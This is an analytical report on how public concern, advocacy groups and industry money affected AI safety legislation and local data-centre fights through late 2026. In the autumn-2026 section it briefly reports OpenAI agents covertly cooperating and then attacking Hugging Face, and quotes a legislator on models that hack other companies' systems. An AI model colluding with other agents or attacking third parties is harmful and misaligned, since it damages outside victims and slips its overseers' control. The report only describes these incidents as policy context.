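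In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a November 2026 CAIS statement that criticised Anthropic for taking severe risks and drew over 1,000 signatures. The statement came out the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which still raised more than $81 billion.

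The main campaign groups work in different ways. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and asks members to contact their representatives. ControlAI mostly briefs politicians and helps constituents write to them. Encode started in 2020 as an American student movement and now spends much of its time on legislation.

Protests about AI safety have been small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said on a podcast that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer. In 2025 a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, some of them outside AI companies' offices. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI helped organise a march in London. Estimates of the crowd range from about 300 to thousands. The low estimate is much closer to the size of earlier AI protests, and even a crowd of several thousand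 would be far smaller than the nuclear freeze rally in New York.

### The laws and bills

The table grades the evidence that campaigning affected each outcome. "Strong" means the outcome is hard to explain without the campaign. "Weak" means the campaign plausibly helped, but other explanations are about as good. "None" means there is no sign the campaign changed the outcome.

| Case | Position in early December 2026 | Evidence of a campaign effect |
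|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Weak |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Strong, mainly through insider advocacy |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Weak |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Removed from a bill in July 2025 | Strong |
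| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Strong |
| British bill on frontier AI | Not introduced | None |
| Federal bills on frontier AI | None has become law | Weak |

### Europe's rules on general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to how people used it. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. National governments added rules for these models during 2022, after lobbying by the Future of Life Institute and others, and agreed on a version within days of ChatGPT's release that November. ChatGPT then made the subject urgent, and the European Parliament proposed stricter rules in June 2023.

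The pause letter may have encouraged the Parliament to write rules for very powerful models. A few weeks after FLI published it, a dozen members working on the act replied with their own open letter. They thought parts of the pause letter were alarmist but agreed with its main message, and they promised rules designed for such models. However, they had already been using ChatGPT for months and would probably have written these rules anyway.

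In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with voluntary codes. France and Germany wanted to protect their young AI companies. The compromise that December kept binding rules and put the heaviest duties on makers of the most capable models, who must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Transformer credits safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies with some of the requirements, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

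There is little sign that voters were following any of this, so the act is better evidence for insider advocacy than for public campaigning. Even the insiders' influence is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT. Insider victories can also be short-lived. Transformer gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded.

### California's veto and its second attempt

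In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, meaning it proposes the idea and often helps write the text. Encode, together with CAIS's political arm and an economic justice group, sponsored SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed.

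The campaign for the bill was unusually visible. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, as did a similar number of Hollywood figures. Supporters' polls found clear majorities in favour, but a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more opposition than support. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used for something dangerous.

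Newsom also asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. They recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener put those ideas into SB 53, again with Encode as a sponsor, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The largest developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law doesn't require a shutdown mechanism, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's liability for catastrophes.

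SB 53 passed after SB 1047 had failed. The two bills differed in content, and SB 53 met less opposition. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other large companies fought it less hard than they had fought SB 1047. Public opinion can't easily explain the different outcomes, because few voters had heard of either bill and they had no obvious reason to like SB 53 much more.

The sponsors' influence is easier to see. Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto, so Newsom would have had no reason to appoint the experts whose report became the basis of SB 53. California might have passed some AI safety law eventually, but probably not this one in 2025. This is strong evidence that a few organised advocates changed the law, but much weaker evidence that a worried public did, because the bill that got the most publicity failed.

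### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with large majorities in both houses. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former software engineer, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. As passed, it would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

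Governor Kathy Hochul spent the next six months negotiating changes. Technology companies wanted a weaker law, and more than 150 parents signed a letter asking Hochul not to change the bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul signed the act about a week later, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. The final version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But it requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

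The parents and safety groups may have helped Hochul decide to sign the bill despite the president's order. They didn't get the version they asked for, and California had by then given her an easy compromise to copy.

### Ninety-nine senators against a moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Large technology companies and investors supported a ban because they did not want to follow fifty sets of rules. If the ban had become law, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act could have taken effect as written.

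Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, musicians, AI safety organisations and conservatives such as Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She agreed to a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned the deal a day later after critics said the exemptions wouldn't work. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

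The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could defeat it by voting with all the Democrats. Campaigners had to persuade only a handful of senators, which is far easier than assembling a majority for a new law.

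The moratorium's defeat is still among the best evidence that campaigning has affected AI policy. It failed after an organised outcry, even though the House had passed it and the White House supported it. But much of the outcry came from state officials defending their own powers, and many of the other groups were concerned about children or musicians. A campaign about extinction alone would probably not have worked.

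The victory was also incomplete. Supporters of a moratorium tried and failed to add one to a defence bill later in 2025, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### A law after two deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later spoke in favour of SB 243, State Senator Steve Padilla's California bill on companion chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. The legislature passed SB 243 almost unanimously the next month, and Governor Newsom signed it in October.

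Companies must now have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and they must remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. Padilla had introduced the bill months before the Raine lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have prompted the bill, but it made voting against it much harder to defend. The deaths, the lawsuits and the parents' testimony are the best explanation for the law's subject and timing.

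On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots unless companies could show they were unlikely to encourage harm such as suicide. Common Sense Media, a large child-safety group, had sponsored the bill, but Newsom thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors. So even with grieving parents, near-unanimous support from legislators and a concrete harm, public concern got only the milder bill into law.

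### The British bill that hasn't come

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models. It won the election that July, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. Britain had already set up a taskforce and then an AI Safety Institute in 2023.

ControlAI has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to call publicly for binding regulation of powerful AI. This is an achievement, since few of them had mentioned the subject before, and it shows that briefings can change what politicians are willing to say. But a hundred is only about 7% of the roughly 1,450 members of the two houses, and signing a statement carries little risk for them. The government also controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so supporters outside the cabinet can ask questions and hold debates but can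 rarely pass a bill that ministers oppose.

ControlAI's campaign has brought AI safety to Parliament's attention but has not produced legislation so far. Ministers have had reasons to wait, including wanting to attract AI companies and avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration. The campaign may still help if a government later wants a bill and finds that support already exists.

### What happened in autumn 2026

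In September 2026, public attention to AI risk rose suddenly, and within three months members of Congress had proposed several strong bills. The order of events helps show which events could have caused others.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Two members of the House draft a federal framework that would override state laws for three years |
| July | OpenAI agents attack the AI company Hugging Face |
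| 23 July | Sponsors propose the original FRONTIER Act |
| Late July | More than 1,300 AI company employees call for ways to slow development |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| 14 September | Reports describe a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models |
| 23 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveil the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
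| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 19 November | Sponsors publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act |
| By 4 December | The MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act are all public |

Coxon had spent three years researching AI training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes the long social media post in which Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Other researchers had quit with similar warnings, but this time two senior Anthropic employees publicly backed much of what Coxon had written. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

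Sources disagree about the date of the post. Nolan gives Monday, 7 September. Queally (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, gives Tuesday, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, give 9 September. The time encoded in the post's identification number shows that it went up at about 8 p.m. on Tuesday in Washington, when it was already 9 September in Europe.

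The post had more than 115 million views within a couple of days, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Views don't measure how many people saw the post or how much they cared. But attention clearly rose, and Hiscott and Hendrycks write that the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. Later that month, 73% of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

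### Congress had already started

Coxon's resignation can't be the reason Congress took up frontier AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted an AI bill. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced systems. On 23 July Obernolte and five colleagues, including Trahan, followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. In August, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of Congress had also demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face attack.

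Senators were also working on AI legislation. On the morning of 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. This was about a day and a half after Coxon's post, too soon for them to have negotiated a bipartisan bill from nothing. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the draft, which would have given AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and overridden state AI laws.

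So the summer's incidents explain the start of this activity better than the resignation does. They may also explain why the resignation attracted so much attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that people had warned about AI risk for years with little effect, that the Hugging Face attack and striking advances in AI then made the public more receptive, and that Coxon's post happened to come at the right time. Nobody can test this directly, but it would explain why earlier resignations didn't attract the same attention.

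The resignation could still have made legislators act faster or ask for more. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (13 September 2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California who later introduced the MONITOR Act, linked the need for legislation to that week's news and warnings. But he also wrote that he had been learning about AI for four years and was already working on other proposals, so the warnings probably added urgency to something he wanted to do anyway.

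Attention didn't quickly lead to floor votes. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In Signé's terms, the decision window was still closed although the agenda window was wide open.

### What campaigners did with the attention

Campaign groups took the opportunity created by Coxon's post, though he was not running a campaign himself. On 16 September, eight days after the post, a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter listing its minimum demands. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Encode, FLI and CAIS's political arm signed it, as did groups with much broader interests, such as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted binding safety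 standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to be stricter.

This supports da Rui and Fournes's argument that a movement has to exist before the event that makes it powerful. A new group could not have gathered so many established organisations in a week. The letter's effect is harder to judge, because legislators were already drafting some of what it demanded.

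The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to what the more radical campaigners want. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced it earlier in September. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. The ban would also cover systems that show warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify themselves. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison.

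The bill would enact the central demand of FLI's 2025 statement and came within a year of it, so campaigners plausibly influenced its content. It is less clear whether they influenced its timing, because Sanders had already introduced a bill on AI companies' wealth in June, and the two sponsors could have been preparing this one before Coxon resigned. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the coalition's letter, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

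### Three stronger bills

By early December three other bills had a more realistic chance of passing. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
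| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would let the government require human oversight of AI research, which could in effect ban companies from fully automating that research. It would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. But the sponsors were still circulating it as a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

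The sponsors cite the incidents and experts more than voters. A press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), quotes Jacobs on models that "hack other companies' systems" and Beyer on recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs also said that Americans were rightly concerned. Politicians rarely credit public pressure for their decisions, as Meyer observed about nuclear weapons, so these statements don't rule out its influence.

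The most revealing change concerns state laws. The June draft would have overridden them for three years. The sponsors of July's FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). September's Senate draft would also have overridden state laws. All three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place, as the coalition had asked. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

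The campaign may well have contributed to that shift, but the change in sponsors could also explain it. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the revised version, although Trahan was still talking to him. Republicans have generally been more eager than Democrats to override state laws. Democrats writing a bill alone can leave out the override without persuading anyone, which makes the bill stronger but less likely to pass. The SAFE AI Act is better evidence of a real change because Maloy, a Republican from Utah, specifically wants states to keep their powers, although Maloy is only one member.

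The election could also have mattered, because Democrats will take back control of Congress in January and so had less reason to bargain in November than in July. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* said on 10 November that the midterms had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Those candidates did not necessarily win because of their support for regulation, especially since voters ranked the economy far above AI.

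Party politics may also explain who wrote the bills. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed. Democrats therefore had more to gain than Republicans from proposing strict rules. Democrats also produced a draft liability bill and a Senate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

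Public attention can create an opportunity for legislation without determining which bill passes. AI companies were offering their own drafts. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) describes a leaked proposal that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers in October. He judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later.

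### Trump's words and the government's actions

President Trump's language on AI changed unevenly during the autumn. On 14 September, less than a week after Coxon's post, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November, Reuters reported, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

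Public attention came before the softer language of October and November and could have caused it. Other possible causes are company heads' requests for government oversight, Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit in late September, and the approaching election. On 18 September Newsom, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti reports that other possible candidates were rushing out AI plans at the same time. Politicians in both parties evidently thought the issue might matter to voters, even if few voters had yet named it as a priority.

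The September explanation fits Trump's words better than his administration's actions. CAIS's newsletter reported in June that the government had restricted Anthropic's Fable model, and the government had lifted the restrictions by early July. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but didn't publish it. Officials were therefore controlling powerful models months before Coxon resigned, while Trump was still dismissing the danger.

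The later measures may owe more to public pressure. Six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House by mid-October, and the task force then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Independent audits were one of the coalition's demands. But Congress hasn't voted on this audit requirement, and a president can drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

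A federal law would last longer, but none of the autumn's bills is close to becoming one. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even with Democrats in charge, a bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

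## Can public concern prevail against well-funded industry opposition?

Some companies and investors that a federal AI law would affect have spent heavily to keep regulation light. Their spending had poor results in the 2026 elections, but too few races were close to show that public concern was the reason. Local campaigns against data centres are better evidence that worried residents can beat rich companies, although those residents mostly worry about electricity bills, noise and land.

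### Quiet and noisy politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a book about corporate takeover rules, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually wins when an issue is technical and few voters follow it. Legislators then rely on lobbyists for expertise, and journalists mostly ignore the subject. Once voters care, politicians can gain or lose votes by taking a side, so lobbyists' expertise and access matter less.

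Some of the history of AI legislation fits this theory. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act during months of quiet negotiation, while the federal plan to stop states from regulating AI collapsed after an outcry. California's SB 1047 seems to be an exception because it failed despite its publicity, but most of that publicity came from celebrities and AI researchers, not voters.

That defence also shows how easy it is to rescue the theory by calling an issue noisy whenever business loses. A fair test needs a separate measure of salience, such as how voters rank the issue. Gilens and Page's finding that business groups outweigh average citizens is not such a test, because it averages over quiet and noisy issues. By that measure of salience, AI regulation was still fairly quiet in mid-2026, when at most 6% of voters in polls named AI as a top issue.

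### Two networks with AI money

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Later press reports put its funds at $125 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among the biggest donors. The network wants light national rules that override state laws. It also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

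Leading the Future copied this strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funds. The strategy aims to raise so much money that legislators are afraid to oppose the industry. If it works, a legislator quietly drops a bill without the super PAC spending anything, so election results can't fully measure its influence.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, but it also has money from the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donation on elections, so the $20 million doesn't belong in the network's campaign spending total, though a gift like this can still free other donors' money for campaigns. The elections were therefore partly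 a contest between AI companies, which makes them a poor test of whether the public can beat the industry.

### Alex Bores and the midterms

The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, according to Sledge. Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

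Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but its money probably wasn't the reason, since the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much. Lasher also had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Other legislators may have learned that writing an AI law attracts millions of dollars in hostile advertising, or that such advertising makes AI a bigger issue. Bores told The Intercept that it does, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), but as the losing candidate he had an obvious reason to prefer that lesson.

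After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That is plausible, but a network seeking allies in both parties also has reason to avoid races that could decide control of Congress.

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most the network spent on a competitive general election race, and Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the night as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Stan notes that in the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost. A national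 swing to the Democrats explains that pattern better than voters rejecting one side's views on AI.

Campaigners for regulation also made threats. Gold (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, that a letter from the group Guardrails Action warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Such a threat works only if candidates think the group can change votes, and the polls gave them little reason to think so. The letter also came less than four weeks before the election, when most candidates had settled their platforms, so the results provide almost no evidence of whether the threat worked.

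### What a few races can show

A super PAC can advertise a high success rate even if its money has no effect. If it backs 16 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and four who each have a 50% chance, an average of 17.2 of the 20 will win without its help, a success rate of 86%.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that a Fairshake spokesman claimed victories in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, so its overall win rate would be just as misleading.

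Defeats are hard to interpret too. If five candidates each have an even chance of winning, one or none will win about 19% of the time. A national swing makes such a run of losses more likely because it hurts all of one party's candidates at once. A super PAC may also spend the most where its candidate is already in trouble, which would make its money look harmful even if it helped.

The results may still have reduced the fear that super PACs depend on. Fairshake and its allies spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, out of the Senate, and Brown won. White argues that legislators now have less reason to fear the crypto industry, and the same is probably true of the AI industry. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, which is more than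 enough to fund a primary challenge against a single state legislator.

### Hundreds of groups against data centres

Local disputes over data centres provide many more cases. Data Center Watch, whose figures are the most widely quoted, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states by March 2025. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the number had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) put it at 843 by the summer, with groups in every state except Hawaii. Some of the growth may come from wider searching, since the first count covered only 28 states. That count also included groups fighting related power plants and transmission lines.

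The public mostly agrees with these groups. Jones reports that seven in ten Americans polled by Gallup opposed an AI data centre in their area, with 48% strongly opposed and 7% strongly in favour. In November, data centres lost 40 of 41 local US ballot votes (Stanciuc, 2026). Opponents presumably forced votes where they expected to win, but the measures passed in ten states, and AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) describes the anger as crossing political divides.

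### From protest to zoning ban in Peculiar

Local groups usually begin with online petitions, letters and comments at public meetings. In Wake County, North Carolina, residents petitioned and went to meetings until the developer withdrew. One resident told local media that utility customers, not the developer, pay for new infrastructure.

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* describes a dispute in Peculiar, a small town in Missouri, where Diode Ventures proposed a $1.5 billion data centre. Residents formed a group named Don't Dump Data in Peculiar and objected to the noise, the look of the buildings and the likely effect on house prices. Their opposition had begun by June 2024. In August the town's elected aldermen sent the proposal back to the planning committee. On 3 October the planning commission announced an ordinance that removed data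 centres from the town's zoning rules. It applied from 17 October and effectively ended the project.

### What "blocked or delayed" means

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which does research for AI and other technology companies. It compiled its first report using language models and human analysts (Exponent, 2025). It publishes headline totals but sells the detailed data for later quarters (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*), so outsiders can't easily check the totals. A company that sells information about political risk also benefits when the risk looks large.

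A second series comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) covers projects up to May, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives Relae's third-quarter figures.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | About two years to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | $64 billion |
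| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| TechSpot, from Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Carbon Direct | January 2024–May 2026 | Blocked, withdrawn or stalled | 46 projects, over $170 billion |
| McLaren, from Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |

Data Center Watch found more projects in three months than Carbon Direct found in over two years, so the definition matters a great deal. The figure of $64 billion also appears twice with different meanings. (A third figure is simply wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, has a summary line that gives $271 million for all projects since 2024, which must mean billion.)

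Data Center Watch calls a project "blocked" if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. A project is "delayed" if opposition has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. In the first report, $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked and $46 billion delayed.

Two projects make up 60% of that $64 billion. One was a $14 billion development near Phoenix, Arizona, which its developer, Tract, withdrew in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second proposal as a separate project, so the first stayed on the blocked list. The other was the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Virginia. The county had approved its rezoning, but opponents were challenging the decision in court.

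The "delayed" list also includes a $3 billion project in Virginia that county officials had approved three to two, and a $750 million project in Texas that had won its zoning vote. Opponents had lost both votes, though they kept fighting.

The dollar values also measure planned spending, not losses. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that cancellations usually happen during land purchase, zoning and planning, before construction begins. Opposition isn't the only cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) also lists limited power supplies and equipment shortages, and Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming local activists for everything.

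Relae's count of outright cancellations is the more useful measure of what campaigns achieve. Sixteen projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Sixteen is a small number compared with the national building boom, but each cancellation was a defeat for a company with far more money than its opponents.

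### Why local campaigns win

Residents can point to harms they expect to suffer themselves. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names energy bills, land use and local control as voters' main concerns. Messages about environmental harms ranked first in the Social Change Lab's message trial.

Visible local harms can't fully explain the opposition to data centres. Fortune (2026) reported on 22 June that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. A petition against one project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, and many of the signers must live elsewhere. News coverage and fear of higher bills have evidently spread the opposition well beyond the building sites. But a local campaign needs only a few hundred determined people in the right town.

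People who oppose a local data centre know who will decide on it, and they can remove that person from office. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre. A member of Congress who votes against an AI safety bill faces no comparable threat.

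Most importantly, a data centre needs local permission. Many towns had no rules on data centres before the boom, according to UC Davis, but they already had the power to write some. A council can refuse a permit or change its zoning within weeks. By contrast, a company in the United States can train a frontier model without any official's approval, so protesters outside its office are asking for a voluntary concession. Requiring approval would take a new law, and passing a law is much harder than defeating a bill.

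The success rate of local campaigns is harder to estimate. Carbon Direct concludes that a project's fate is largely settled by its first public hearing against organised opposition, and that late offers of benefits don't help. But all 46 projects in its study were blocked, withdrawn or stalled, so the data would not include projects where a late offer won people over. Carbon Direct also found that the communities most exposed to environmental burdens were the least represented among those that successfully opposed a project, which suggests that concern isn't enough without the time and skill to organise.

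### Does this help AI safety laws?

Opposition to data centres has reached state and national politics. Data Center Watch reports that legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, and that Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how winning Democrats in Texas campaigned on the issue. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called for a moratorium, and James Talarico, the senator-elect, wants to end a tax break for data centres. The issue may have won them votes, but Democrats did well across the country, and McLaren links to a report that local data centres had mixed effects on voting in rural counties.

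These politicians have promised to regulate buildings, taxes and electricity, which they can do without addressing the safety of AI models. New York is the clearest example. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, who had weakened the RAISE Act, launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. She evidently found it easier to stop construction than to restrict models, because voters could see the construction and few were following the models.

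Public opposition to data centres hasn't turned into demand for AI regulation. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys in 2026, opposition to local data centres rose sharply, but demand for AI regulation hardly changed.

Some campaigners hope that blocking data centres will at least slow AI development. So far it has mostly moved construction elsewhere, as Tract's second project shows. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026, while the large technology companies planned to spend $725 billion this year, mostly on data centres. Developers couldn't escape a national moratorium by moving to the next county. Some leading House Democrats called for one in November, but it would need to pass Congress.

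Local campaigns could still help by showing legislators that they can oppose the AI industry and win. Safety campaigners might gain more by recreating the conditions that made the local victories possible. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would require officials to approve each advanced model before its release, and the public could try to influence that decision, as opponents of GM crops did in Europe. Getting such a system through Congress would still require national pressure of a kind that data centre groups have not yet had to apply.

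## Did public concern bring money to AI safety research?

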